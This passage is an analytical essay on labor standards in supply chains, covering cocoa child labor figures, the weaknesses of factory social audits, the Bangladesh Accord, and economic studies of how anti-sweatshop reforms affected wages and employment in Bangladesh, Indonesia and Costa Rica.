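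NORC's results for the later years partly support this objection. Among cocoa-growing households, NORC found no such rise in hazardous child labor between 2013/14 and 2018/19, while production grew by 14 percent. NORC suggested that programs to help children might be working. That is possible, but the survey didn't compare villages with programs to similar villages without them. A steady rate also falls far short of a 70 percent cut, and growth in cocoa production doesn't make the work safer for the additional children who do it.

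The World Cocoa Foundation, which represents the companies, had responded similarly to Tulane's survey. It pointed to "promising signs of progress" and called child labor both a symptom and a cause of poverty, according to Comunicaffe, a coffee and cocoa trade site.

### Newer figures

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since 2018/19. In June 2026 the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline still gave 1.56 million as the current number in *Cocoa must yield living income, free from deforestation and child labour* (2026). A smaller survey shows how quickly the figure can change. The International Cocoa Initiative, an industry-supported foundation, surveyed over 1,400 households in Côte d'Ivoire during the pandemic lockdown of 2020. Reuters' *Child labour on Ivory Coast cocoa farms rises during pandemic, study finds* (2020) reports that the share of children in child labor had risen from 16 to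 19.4 percent. Families short of money may have needed their children's help, as Basu and Van would expect, but closed schools could also explain the rise.

Since 2020 the companies have mainly reported how many households they monitor. By September 2025 members of the International Cocoa Initiative covered 1.33 million households in four African countries and had identified 282,977 children in child labor, according to allAfrica's *Cacaoculture/Lutte contre le travail des enfants*. They had given 90 percent of those children support such as school supplies or a birth certificate.

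These are cases that monitors found, so they can't replace a survey. The same report implies that about 2.5 million children lived in the monitored households, so monitors identified only 11 percent of them as child laborers. If NORC's 45 percent applied to those households, the monitors would have found about one case in four. Conditions may have improved since 2019, and two of the countries weren't in NORC's survey. But a farmer also has a reason to hide a working child from someone who represents his buyer. A rise in the number of cases could therefore mean better monitoring, more child labor, or both.

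### Why the promise survived

The chocolate companies signed the protocol to avoid a labeling law, and they succeeded. After that, missing a deadline brought bad publicity and more talks, but no predictable loss of sales. To restore the threat of a law, Harkin and Engel would have had to start again in Congress and admit that their agreement had failed. Setting a new deadline was easier for everyone in the talks, which did not include the farmers or their children.

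The 2020 target was also collective. Cocoa from many farms is mixed before it reaches the exporter, and the protocol didn't assign each company a share of the 70 percent. A company that paid farmers more would have borne the whole cost while its competitors shared the credit for any fall in the total. Cambodia's factory owners had faced the same problem until their government reserved the quota for factories that accepted inspections, but nobody could exclude a chocolate company from the American market for doing too little.

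Local enforcement was also weak. Labor inspectors in Côte d'Ivoire had no authority to impose penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Most of the children worked on their families' farms, so few had an employer to punish. Between 2013 and 2017, someone other than a parent forced an estimated 1.7 of every 1,000 child cocoa workers in Côte d'Ivoire's main growing areas to work, and 20 of every 1,000 in Ghana's.

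Both the industry and its critics say that farmers need higher incomes. Basu and Van's model supports this view, but on a family farm a higher cocoa price makes each hour of the children's work more valuable even as it makes the family less dependent on that work. A payment that doesn't depend on how much cocoa the family grows, such as one linked to school attendance, would reduce the family's dependence without making the children's work more valuable.

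The EU's coming ban on forced-labor products could affect cocoa from farms where traffickers supply the workers, but it would probably not apply to cocoa from a farm where a 12-year-old carries sacks for her father.

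## Factory audits, certificates and the Bangladesh Accord

Clothing brands have used factory inspections and certificates since the 1990s. Yet a factory in Karachi received a certificate for good working conditions three weeks before a fire there killed more than 250 people, and auditors visited Rana Plaza ten months before it collapsed.

*Fig Leaf for Fashion* (Kelly, Miedema and colleagues, 2019) traces factory auditing to the sweatshop scandals of the 1990s. Brands responded with codes of conduct for their suppliers and hired firms to check compliance. The first codes typically left out the right to organize and a living wage, and they didn't commit the brands to sharing the cost of improvements.

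### What happens in a social audit

The Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a platform of European companies, runs one of the largest programs. *More for show than safety*, by the Berlin human rights law group ECCHR, describes how it works. The factory first fills out a questionnaire about itself. Auditors then walk through the building, interview managers and workers, and read the files. Their report goes into a database that other member companies can consult, and its results stay valid for three years. If the auditors find violations, the factory has to correct them and the auditors check again.

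A factory audit usually takes a few days at most. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) cites a former brand representative who said that auditors get one or two days to cover everything from wages to safety, so they see mainly what managers bring them. Brands seldom order thorough investigations, such as one of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days and uncovered several thousand undocumented or irregular workers.

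Either the brand or the factory pays for an audit. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 analysis of a supplier to 70 brands, in which the factory had to pay for nearly half the audits. Each audit cost between $645 and $3,700. The audit report goes to whoever paid for it, so the workers it describes rarely see it.

### How a factory passes

Managers often know the date of an audit, or at least the weeks in which to expect it, so they can clear blocked exits, unlock doors and tell workers what to say beforehand. Consultants in China, Bangladesh, India and Malaysia help factories produce false records of wages and hours. One auditor who works in Thailand and Myanmar has learned to ask workers whether they visited the pagoda on Sunday instead of asking directly about overtime, which managers have coached them to deny.

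Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. Some managers tell them that they will lose their jobs after a bad audit, which may be true. One woman who was being harassed told Human Rights Watch that she wanted the harassment to stop but didn't want buyers to cancel orders. Interviews away from the factory would help, but only 10 percent of 250 fashion brands surveyed in 2020 reported using them.

Other abuses happen in factories that auditors never visit. Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman (2019), in *Multi–stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza*, describe how exporters pass some orders to smaller, often unregistered factories, where pay is lower, hours are longer and conditions are more dangerous. The buyer may not know about this subcontracting, which can let the main factory keep its own working hours within the limit.

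Auditors who find violations risk losing business. The owner of one auditing firm said suppliers ask for someone "flexible" and mention the 50 or 100 audits that could follow. At $1,000 an audit, a firm that insists on a strict report could lose $50,000 or more in later work. The problem remains when the brand pays. An auditor in Myanmar recorded more than 20 violations in an audit for a Japanese brand, and her supervisor cut them to nine because the brand wanted the factory to pass.

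### The fire at Ali Enterprises

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mostly for the German discount retailer KiK. On 20 August 2012 it received a certificate under SA8000, a standard that includes health and safety requirements. The factory caught fire on 11 September. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, the building had no fire alarms, bars covered the windows, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and an illegal wooden mezzanine burned and blocked the stairs.

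Social Accountability International wrote the SA8000 standard, and a related body accredited the companies that certified factories against it. One of these companies, Italy's RINA, issued the factory's certificate without ever visiting. It had subcontracted the inspection to a local firm, RI&CA, which had no accreditation of its own and approved an unusually high share of Pakistani factories.

RINA defended the audit in a statement posted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, saying that the factory had met the standard and that conditions must have changed in the two months before the fire. KiK similarly said in the Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an outside firm had audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings remained.

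Aleem Ahmed, who worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came. If so, the factory could have passed because the inspectors saw adequate equipment and reported it honestly. But they could also have compared the number of workers with the factory's social security registrations. Police estimated that 1,293 people were in the building during the fire, while the factory had registered only 268 employees with the social security office.

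### The audits inside Rana Plaza

In June 2012 an affiliate of the German company TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, one of the five factories in Rana Plaza. According to ECCHR, the audit report missed child labor and forced overtime and described the building's construction quality as good. The Clean Clothes Campaign's briefing *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) adds that another auditing company, Bureau Veritas, overlooked obvious building violations when it audited a second factory there.

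TÜV Rheinland replies that its auditors had no training in structural engineering and that the building's structure was outside the scope of the audit. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that a German government office for complaints against multinational companies found no sign that the audit had contributed to the collapse. This is a reasonable defense against blame for the structural failure, but it doesn't explain why auditors who couldn't judge the construction called it good. A buyer reading the report would have found that assessment reassuring.

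A better audit might still not have saved the workers at Rana Plaza, because the danger was already known and they lacked the power to refuse to go in. Kabeer and colleagues recount that a municipal engineer looked at cracks in the building the day before it collapsed, judged it unsafe and recommended evacuation. The shops and a bank branch closed, but the garment factories ordered their workers to come back the next morning or lose their jobs.

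### What thousands of audits show

Nike gave the political scientist Richard Locke its records of audits at more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause found that conditions at almost 80 percent of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. That figure makes the results look slightly worse than they were, since it includes good factories that stayed good. The scores also miss a lot. Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican T-shirt factories that Nike's auditors had scored about equally, and found that one paid better and gave its workers more control over production. Locke thinks audits work best when buyers also help suppliers with scheduling and quality, so that they need less overtime.

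*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

The finding on payment could also arise because brands pay for audits at factories they already distrust, which may really have more violations. Esther Duflo and her colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They randomly selected some factories to have auditors assigned to them and paid from a central fund. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

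Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University reviewed more than two decades of company codes in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021) and reported that almost half of about 40,000 audits relied on false or unreliable information. Brands therefore often can't tell from audits whether their codes are working. A fall in recorded violations may mean that factories have improved, or that they have hired better consultants to help them pass audits.

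Surveys that workers answer privately show how much audits can miss. ELEVATE, an auditing firm, asked workers in Bangladesh about sexual harassment, and 30 percent said they had experienced or witnessed it. According to Human Rights Watch, the firm's audits there in the same period recorded inhumane treatment, a category that includes harassment, at a rate of 0.18 percent. The two rates measure different things, and several workers may have witnessed the same incident. But if nearly a third of workers know of harassment, effective audits should find it in far more than one factory in 500.

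Audits are also weak on union rights. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that most of the Bangladeshi audit reports it studied barely discussed freedom of association, and that some reused text from other factories' reports.

### Choosing the easier label

SA8000 requires a living wage, enough to cover a family's basic needs with a little left over. WRAP, a rival certificate for clothing factories, requires only the wage set by law. Where the legal wage is lower, a factory whose buyers accept either certificate can save money by choosing WRAP. The organization behind SA8000 must then weaken its rules, persuade buyers to insist on them, or accept having fewer factories. In 2019 SA8000 covered 4,108 factories across all industries, while BSCI's audit program, which awards no certificate, covered 62,564.

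A factory can also shop around among the several companies that certify factories against the same standard. The Ali Enterprises case shows the possible consequences. Even a certificate for basic legal compliance does not guarantee that a factory obeys the law. The Clean Clothes Campaign lists Avandia, the Guatemalan clothing company that fired a union's whole committee, among WRAP's failures.

Two organizations have disagreed about whom a fair trade label on coffee should help. Fairtrade International reserved its coffee label for cooperatives of small farmers. Its American member, Fair Trade USA, left at the end of 2011 to certify plantations too. Critics feared that large estates would undercut the cooperatives while shoppers saw similar wording on both packages. But plantation workers often own no land and may be poorer than a cooperative's members, so certifying plantations could also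 help people whom Fairtrade International's label left out.

### A contract and a voluntary program

After Rana Plaza, unions wanted an agreement that brands couldn't abandon when it became expensive. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a contract between brands and unions. Most large American companies refused its legal obligations and formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. The table draws on Kabeer and colleagues and on Sultan, Antara and Islam (2023), in *Ten Years After Rana Plaza*.

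| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 mainly European brands, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi ones | 28 or 29 mainly American companies |
| Legal force | Binding; national courts can enforce arbitration awards | Voluntary |
| Role of unions | Same number of steering committee seats as the brands, with a neutral chair from the ILO | Limited |
| Minimum commitment | Five years, with some duty to keep up orders for the first two | Two years |
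| Factories inspected by April 2018 | 2,022 | 836, about half of them also in the Accord |

Together the Accord and the Alliance inspected about 2,440 different factories, of the more than 4,000 in Bangladesh. When the Alliance, the voluntary program, closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 percent of the required repairs. This doesn't show that a binding contract was unnecessary, because half of the Alliance's factories also answered to the Accord, and the Alliance's members knew that the public would compare the two programs.

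### Inspection, publication and exclusion

The Accord's engineers checked each building's structure, wiring and fire protection. The factory, its buyers and the engineers then agreed on a repair plan with deadlines, and the Accord put the results online, where anyone could see which defects a factory had left unrepaired. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a Bangladeshi factory that TÜV Rheinland had audited under BSCI. The audit had missed a range of safety defects that the Accord had already published.

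The Accord warned factories that fell behind on repairs, and if a factory still refused to make them, every member brand had to stop buying from it. Suppose a factory needs $600,000 of repairs, the Worker Rights Consortium's estimate for an average factory, and earns $50,000 a year from each of ten buyers. If one buyer leaves after a bad audit, the owner loses $50,000 a year and may decide that this is cheaper than the repairs. If eight of the ten buyers belong to the Accord, refusing costs the owner $400,000 a year, so the repairs pay for themselves in 18 months.

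This partly solves the brands' collective action problem, since a member that enforces the rules doesn't lose the factory to another member. But an excluded factory can still sell to non-members or subcontract for other factories, and its workers may lose their jobs. The Accord offered workers more protection during temporary closures for repairs, when they were to keep their regular income. It also gave them two things that people in Rana Plaza had needed more than a certificate, the right to refuse unsafe work and a confidential way to complain.

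### Who paid for the repairs

Brands paid for the inspections through yearly fees. Factory owners had to pay for the repairs, though the contract obliged brands to agree on terms that made this financially feasible, through prices, loans or direct payments. Most factories borrowed, according to Sultan and colleagues. In 2017 the Accord set up a repair fund of $1.4 million, or about $700 for each factory it had inspected.

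Brands didn't pay suppliers more to cover the cost of safe buildings, either. According to research by Mark Anner, cited by Kelly and colleagues, the prices brands paid to Bangladeshi suppliers fell by 13 percent between 2013 and 2018. On a $5.00 shirt that is 65 cents, more than six times the ten cents a shirt that a safe building would cost. Cheaper materials or other changes may explain some of the fall, but brands clearly could have afforded the extra ten cents.

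In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration in The Hague under the contract. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories. The cases showed that the unions could use the contract to get money from a brand, but because both ended in settlements, the arbitrators never ruled on how much a brand must pay to make repairs "feasible".

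### From the Accord to a Bangladeshi council

Bangladesh's factory owners had no seats on the Accord's steering committee and resented foreign inspectors who could put them out of business. After one owner brought a legal challenge, the country's courts ordered the Accord to leave, then allowed it more time to arrange a successor. In June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's inspections, training and complaint handling. Owners, brands and unions each hold a third of the council's seats, whereas unions had held half the seats on the Accord's committee.

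New agreements with the unions kept the brands' legal obligations in place. An International Accord followed in 2021, and a program for Pakistan in 2023. On 9 September 2026 the International Accord announced that 300 brands had signed, its highest number yet. They buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan. According to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*, Pakistan's program covers 452 factories, but four brands that buy there, including Hugo Boss, said they would not sign its renewal.

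Accountability Research Center's *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (2023) reports that 93 percent of the Accord's Bangladeshi factories had made initial repairs by 2021. As of August 2026, inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 safety problems at the 1,759 factories then covered, and the average factory had fixed 81 percent of its problems, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands*. The lower figure doesn't show that buildings have become less safe, because it measures the share of problems fixed rather than the share of factories with initial repairs, and new factories and inspections keep adding problems. The average also gives a missing sign the same weight as a weak column. The Accord says that hundreds of factories still have hazards to repair.

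The current Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a new one, but the Accord had not announced a renewal by 23 September. It had also postponed a plan to accept complaints about wages, contracts and union rights, which was due to start in November 2025.

Even a full set of repairs would leave many people unprotected. In October 2025 at least 16 people died behind locked exits in a fire at a clothing factory and chemical warehouse in Dhaka. As far as the Accord knew, neither was in its program. In 2023 the Accountability Research Center warned of another gap, that the safety programs didn't yet cover gas cylinders or boilers. The Accord has since added boilers. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) reports at least nine deaths at a textile factory that September, after a spark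 from a power line apparently ignited gas near parked vehicles.

Some critics object that the Accord's purpose was too narrow. It did not cover wages or most of the dangers specific to women, and workers told researchers from the Accountability Research Center that production targets had risen so much that they had no time to drink a glass of water. The unions' claim to speak for garment workers was also weak, because fewer than 4 percent of those workers were union members in 2013. Measuring the Accord's effects on jobs and wages requires comparisons with factories outside the program.

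### A penny a pound for tomatoes

The Fair Food Program, which began on most of Florida's tomato farms in 2011, deals with the question of money more directly. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organization, spent years campaigning against restaurant chains and supermarkets. American labor law bars most unions from boycotting their employers' customers, but it doesn't cover farmworkers, so the coalition could legally boycott these companies. McDonald's, Walmart and other buyers eventually signed contracts with the coalition.

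Each buyer pays extra, typically a penny a pound, which growers pass on to the pickers as a separate bonus. At the time, pickers earned about 50 cents for a 32-pound bucket, so the bonus could add as much as 32 cents, or 8 cents if participating buyers took only a quarter of the crop. Buyers must also stop buying from any grower that the program suspends. Its inspectors interview at least half of the workers on a farm, check the payroll, and answer a complaint line day and night. Other farmworkers visit to explain the rules, so pickers know what counts as a violation and can report it months before the next inspection.

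Several large companies have refused to join the program. Publix, a supermarket chain based in Florida, says that growers should include the cost in their prices and that it doesn't get involved in labor disputes. Wendy's stopped buying Florida tomatoes and turned to Mexico, then to greenhouses. Growers fear higher standards because buyers can take their business elsewhere in this way. The program had unusual advantages, since a few large buyers dominated the market and the farms were close together in a country with working courts. Most of the evidence for its success comes from its own inspections and complaint records.

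### How much checking the law requires

Contracts like these bind only the companies that sign them. People harmed by other companies' suppliers have had little success in court. Canadian judges dismissed a $2 billion claim against the retailer Loblaws over Rana Plaza, and a German court ruled in 2019 that four people affected by the Karachi fire had sued KiK too late.

France passed a law in 2017 that requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and try to prevent them. Germany followed in 2021. The EU adopted its own version, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, in 2024. It was to cover EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in yearly sales, but in February 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening it, saying it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

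Under the compromise that EU negotiators reached that December, the law covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in yearly sales, plus foreign companies that sell that much in the EU. They have until July 2029 to comply. A brand with 3,000 employees and €1 billion in sales would have had to obey the original law but is now exempt. The EU also dropped a common rule on when victims can sue for damages, leaving each country to set its own.

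The companies that remain covered must look for serious risks and take suitable steps against them. They may use industry programs or outside inspectors to do so, but they don't have to order a social audit or join the Accord. Much therefore depends on what national regulators accept as proof. Human Rights Watch wants regulators not to treat audits and certificates as sufficient evidence, because a company could otherwise defend its use of a factory like Ali Enterprises by producing the factory's certificate.

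## Experiments and comparisons on jobs, wages and safety

Economists have tried to estimate what jobs and pay Bangladeshi workers would have had if Rana Plaza had not collapsed, by comparing garment workers with other workers and Bangladesh with other countries. The Accord's inspectors could count repairs, but they couldn't measure this. A few economists have also run experiments. In one, a lottery decided which factories faced stricter enforcement, and in another, a lottery decided which applicants got a factory job.

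### Three versions of one Bangladeshi study

Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath published their study of Bangladeshi garment workers three times, and their conclusion about wages changed. They used six rounds of the national Labor Force Survey from between 2003 and 2016. Each round covered more than 100,000 people of working age, and the last two covered more than 300,000.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2019), in *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, compared garment workers with workers in other industries. They reported that conditions improved and that women's wages rose in the months after the collapse, then declined. The next version (Bossavie, Cho and Heath 2020) used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other industries. For women, food and drink manufacturing made up about 30 percent of the mix, and mineral products such as glass or bricks made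 up 29 percent. Relative to this mix, women's garment wages were 20 percent above their pre-collapse level in late 2013 but about 20 percent below it by 2016. This erased most of the wage advantage women had in garment work before the collapse, when it paid them 24 percent more than comparable jobs. Women were also 19 percentage points less likely to have a written contract, though the evidence for this was weaker.

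A known flaw in the comparison is that women's pay in the garment industry and in the chosen mix had not moved in parallel before 2013. A second mix, matched on wages alone, tracked garment pay better and gave similar results. From 2005 to 2013 the survey asked about weekly earnings, and afterwards it asked about monthly earnings. This change could also distort the trend if garment workers answered the two questions differently from other people.

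Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in the *Journal of Development Economics*, report that wages rose by about 10 percent rather than falling. They had switched to a triple difference, which adds a comparison between places. According to Nagashima's *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector* (2024), they expected foreign pressure to matter most in Dhaka, Gazipur, Narayanganj and Chittagong, the four districts with most of the export factories. The invented figures below show how the extra comparison can reverse a result.

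| Change in pay | Garment workers | Other workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four export districts | +5% | +15% | −10 points |
| Other districts | −5% | +15% | −20 points |

Garment workers' pay fell behind by 10 percent in the export districts, but by 20 points in districts that the reforms hardly reached. The triple difference, which takes both declines into account, therefore estimates that the reforms raised garment workers' pay by 10 points, whereas data from the export districts alone would suggest a loss.

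That conclusion fails if the reforms also hurt garment workers in the other districts. After the collapse, buyers became more reluctant to let suppliers subcontract to small factories. If some of those factories were outside the four districts and cut wages when they lost orders, the triple difference would count their workers' loss as a gain for garment workers in the four districts. The published design is still better suited to a policy aimed at exporters. Heath (2024) wrote in *Policy solutions to improve working conditions in export manufacturing* that the reforms had raised wages and improved working conditions.

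Part of the wage increase may have come from a higher legal minimum. In December 2013 the government raised the lowest legal wage for garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month, or about $68. But in the 2020 version, Bossavie and colleagues estimated that only 4.6 percent of garment workers had earned less than 5,300 taka in base pay early in 2013. The new minimum could explain a 10 percent average increase only if factories also raised pay for many better-paid workers, perhaps because each of the industry's seven skill grades has its own minimum.

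### What the conditions index leaves out

The published article also found that working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions follow a bell curve, a worker in the middle would move to conditions better than those of about 79 percent of workers before the change. This improvement is large, but it covers only what workers could report in a household survey, such as sick leave, maternity leave, injuries, abuse and obvious dangers, and not structural faults such as weak columns.

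The survey also didn't ask about injuries, danger and abuse until 2013, so researchers had only one quarter of answers from before the collapse. That is too little to show whether those problems were already becoming less common.

Deaths would be a more direct measure of safety, but disasters are rare and the records are poor. In her work in progress, *Effects of Safety Law Enforcement on the Manufacturing Industry*, Pervin compares accidents reported in newspapers from 2005 to 2009 with a list that the Solidarity Center compiled from November 2012 to November 2019. Deaths and injuries were much lower in the later period, but only when she excluded Rana Plaza. She cautions that the lists may be incomplete and may not be comparable. The Accord's engineering records are better evidence that buildings became safer.

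### Jobs that Bangladesh did not add

Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, used a synthetic control to study how the activism that followed the Rana Plaza collapse affected Bangladesh's garment industry. They estimated that the country had 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment workers by 2017 than it would have had without the activism.

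The 28 percent is a shortfall from expected growth, not the share of garment workers who lost their jobs. According to Pervin, the industry employed 2.8 million people in 2008–09 and 4 million in both 2012–13 and 2017–18. If these figures are right, the synthetic Bangladesh had about 5.6 million garment workers in 2017. The difference of 1.6 million is mostly people whom the factories never hired. Powell, whose argument against sweatshop regulation relies on such people, describes the 28 percent the same way in an article for the Independent Institute.

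The industry would have had to grow by about 40 percent in roughly four years to reach 5.6 million. That is plausible, since it had grown by 43 percent in the previous four.

The estimate could be right even though Bangladesh's share of the world's clothing exports rose from 4.2 percent in 2010 to 6.4 percent in 2018. Factories can export more without hiring if they install better machines or set higher production targets. China's clothing exports were also falling after 2013, partly because its wages had risen. Buyers were looking for other suppliers, and Bangladesh may have won fewer of their orders than it otherwise would have.

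A bigger problem is that the number of workers may be unreliable. The total stays at 4 million for five years, which looks more like an estimate that nobody has updated than a count. If the true figure for 2017 was 4.6 million, the shortfall from 5.6 million would be 18 percent. The Labor Force Survey, which collects data from households instead of factories, shows that garment employment dipped after the collapse but had recovered by 2015.

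The fall in the number of factories is also hard to interpret. Bossavie and colleagues report that fewer factories were registered with the manufacturers' association after the collapse, but total employment didn't noticeably decline. They suggest that unsafe factories closed and others took over the work. Grier and colleagues count each closure as a loss, even if the building was close to collapse.

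### Are Bangladesh's neighbors a fair comparison?

Grier and colleagues compared Bangladesh with its near neighbors, according to *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that favors free markets. The neighbors have similar wages and climates and ship to the same customers, but they are also where buyers leaving Bangladesh would go.

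Suppose the reforms moved 100,000 jobs from Bangladesh, with 4 million garment workers, to a neighbor with 500,000. That would cut Bangladesh's garment jobs by 2.5 percent and raise the neighbor's by 20 percent. A researcher who used that neighbor as the comparison would assume that, without the reforms, Bangladesh's garment jobs would also have grown by 20 percent, to 4.8 million. The actual total of 3.9 million would then look like a 19 percent loss, more than seven times the true effect.

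How much this matters depends on where the orders went. Bossavie and colleagues found no noticeable change in the export trends of Bangladesh's main competitors after 2013, apart from China's decline, so a large shift to one neighbor seems unlikely. But a small neighbor could have gained many jobs relative to its size without a noticeable change in world trade figures.

Bangladesh's garment industry is also much larger than the industries it is compared with. A weighted average of them can't exceed the largest, so it can match Bangladesh only in its rate of growth. Industries often slow down as they mature, so Bangladesh's might have slowed after 2013 even if those of its smaller neighbors kept growing. The higher minimum wage also raised labor costs at about the same time as the inspections, and the estimate can't separate the effects of the two.

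Pervin avoided foreign comparisons by looking within Bangladesh. She compared 20 sub-districts where garments provided more than 40 percent of registered jobs in 2009 with 480 others. Between 2001 and 2011, employment grew by about 13,000 people a year in the average garment-heavy sub-district and by about 1,000 in the others. Between 2009 and 2019, registered employment didn't grow in the garment-heavy sub-districts, while the others each gained about 300 jobs a year.

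Her earlier figures come from population censuses, which cover everyone who works, and her later ones from lists of registered businesses with at least ten workers, so the change in trend may partly reflect a change in what she measured. The national industry added 1.2 million workers between 2008–09 and 2012–13. If the garment-heavy places had no more registered jobs in 2019 than in 2009, either the new factories had opened in other parts of the country or these places lost whatever they had gained by 2013, and only the latter would be a loss of jobs for Bangladesh.

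There is little sign that buyers abandoned the country. The World Bank's *A new way to mitigate buyer risk in apparel* reported that progress on safety was bringing back buyers who had left after Rana Plaza and attracting some who had stayed away. Pervin also describes a study of 39 publicly traded clothing retailers that bought heavily from Bangladesh. Their share prices fell on the day of the collapse, but the effect had faded by the next day. Together, these sources make it likely that job growth slowed after 2013, but they don't establish that it slowed by 28 percent or that safety inspections caused the slowdown.

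### The campaign against Nike's suppliers in Indonesia

In the 1990s, Indonesian factories that made shoes and clothing for Nike, Reebok and Adidas came under pressure from abroad as activists campaigned against their low pay. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in the targeted districts and industries with other plants, before and after the campaigns began.

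Harrison and Scorse found large real wage increases at Indonesian plants targeted by anti-sweatshop campaigns. Profits and investment fell and small plants became more likely to close, but the campaigns had no significant effect on employment. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that the campaigns and a higher minimum wage together raised unskilled workers' real pay at targeted plants by 50 percent. Surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the closures, although activism "probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia". Unlike the campaigns, the minimum wage reduced unskilled employment.

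Harrison and Scorse's data cover 1990 to 1996. They stopped there because the currency crisis of 1997 made it almost impossible to isolate the effect of anything else. If a buyer reacted to the campaigns by gradually moving new orders to Vietnam, these data would hardly show it.

Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, found that the campaigns reduced employment at multinational companies in Indonesia. He argues that earlier researchers missed the job losses because the targeted and untargeted plants were different kinds of firms.

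For example, suppose targeted exporters would have expanded their workforce by 10 percent without the campaigns, while plants that sold mainly in Indonesia expanded by 2 percent. If the campaigns reduced the exporters' growth by 8 percentage points, both groups grow by 2 percent and the difference-in-differences estimate is zero. Comparing the targeted exporters with exporters of similar size that activists had ignored would reveal the loss.

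This is a reasonable criticism, because a brand's suppliers are rarely typical factories. But researchers can match plants only on characteristics in the data, and plants without a close match drop out of the comparison. Makioka's finding also concerns multinationals, so other employers may have hired some of the same workers. The wage gains are therefore better established than the claim that they eliminated no jobs.

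### Supplier codes in Costa Rica

Researchers can use Costa Rica's tax records to trace how one company's code for its suppliers affects other firms. In *Responsible Sourcing?* (2022), Alonso Alfaro-Ureña, Benjamin Faber, Cecile Gaubert, Isabela Manelici and José Vásquez recorded when multinationals operating in the country introduced such codes, starting in 2009. They linked those dates to data on which firms sold to each multinational and whom those firms employed. They could then compare how suppliers changed after a customer introduced a code with how suppliers changed when their customers had not introduced one.

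After a multinational introduced a code, its suppliers' sales and employment fell. Low-paid workers already at these firms got higher pay, but the share of low-wage jobs there declined. The codes were evidently more than publicity, since empty promises would not have changed pay or jobs.

Alfaro-Ureña and his colleagues then used a model to estimate the effect on the rest of the country. In the model, a code works partly like an export tax, because foreign companies pay more for what they buy. But workers whom the suppliers no longer hire look for jobs elsewhere, which pushes down wages there. The suppliers' higher costs also raise prices for Costa Rican customers. Roughly a third of low-wage workers had jobs at affected suppliers before the codes, and they gained, while most other low-wage workers lost.

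Low-wage workers as a group could still benefit overall, as Kates and Coakley argued about sweatshop regulation, if the winners gained more than the others lost. Studies of only regulated factories miss the losses elsewhere. For Costa Rica, however, those losses are estimates from a model and depend on its assumptions about how easily people change jobs, whereas the records directly show the changes at the suppliers.

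### A trial of safety committees

Laura Boudreau of Columbia University avoided having to compare unlike factories. Bangladesh amended its labor law after Rana Plaza to require safety committees of workers and managers, but it had few officials to enforce the rule. The Alliance, the voluntary program of mainly American buyers, agreed to enforce it at its suppliers and let Boudreau randomly choose which suppliers went first.

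*Multinational enforcement of labor law* reports on 41 factories that began the program immediately in 2017 and 2018 and 43 that began about 11 months later. For six months, the Alliance required the first group to report what their committees did and checked on them by email, telephone and visits. Boudreau's team spent three full days at each factory, one before the program and the others about five and nine months later. The Alliance helped pay for the study but had no right to review or block it.

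Compliance with the law improved significantly. According to Pervin's summary of the early results, the effects on wages and employment were close to zero, and productivity rose slightly, if at all. But an index of workers' well-being, which combined job satisfaction and mental health with absences and resignations, got worse. Boudreau suggests that the program raised workers' expectations and then disappointed them. Workers who have learned that managers must listen to complaints may be angrier when nothing happens.

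This is the strongest evidence that enforcing a safety rule need not reduce employment, but it concerns an inexpensive rule. A committee needs meetings and some training, whereas the Worker Rights Consortium estimated that bringing an average factory up to standard would cost $600,000. The study also covered only 84 factories, so a modest loss of jobs could have gone undetected. The factories had already been through several years of inspections, and large foreign buyers supported the program. For factories without such buyers, building up the government's own ability to enforce the law is essential, according to Columbia Business School's summary of the research.

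### Factory jobs by lottery in Ethiopia

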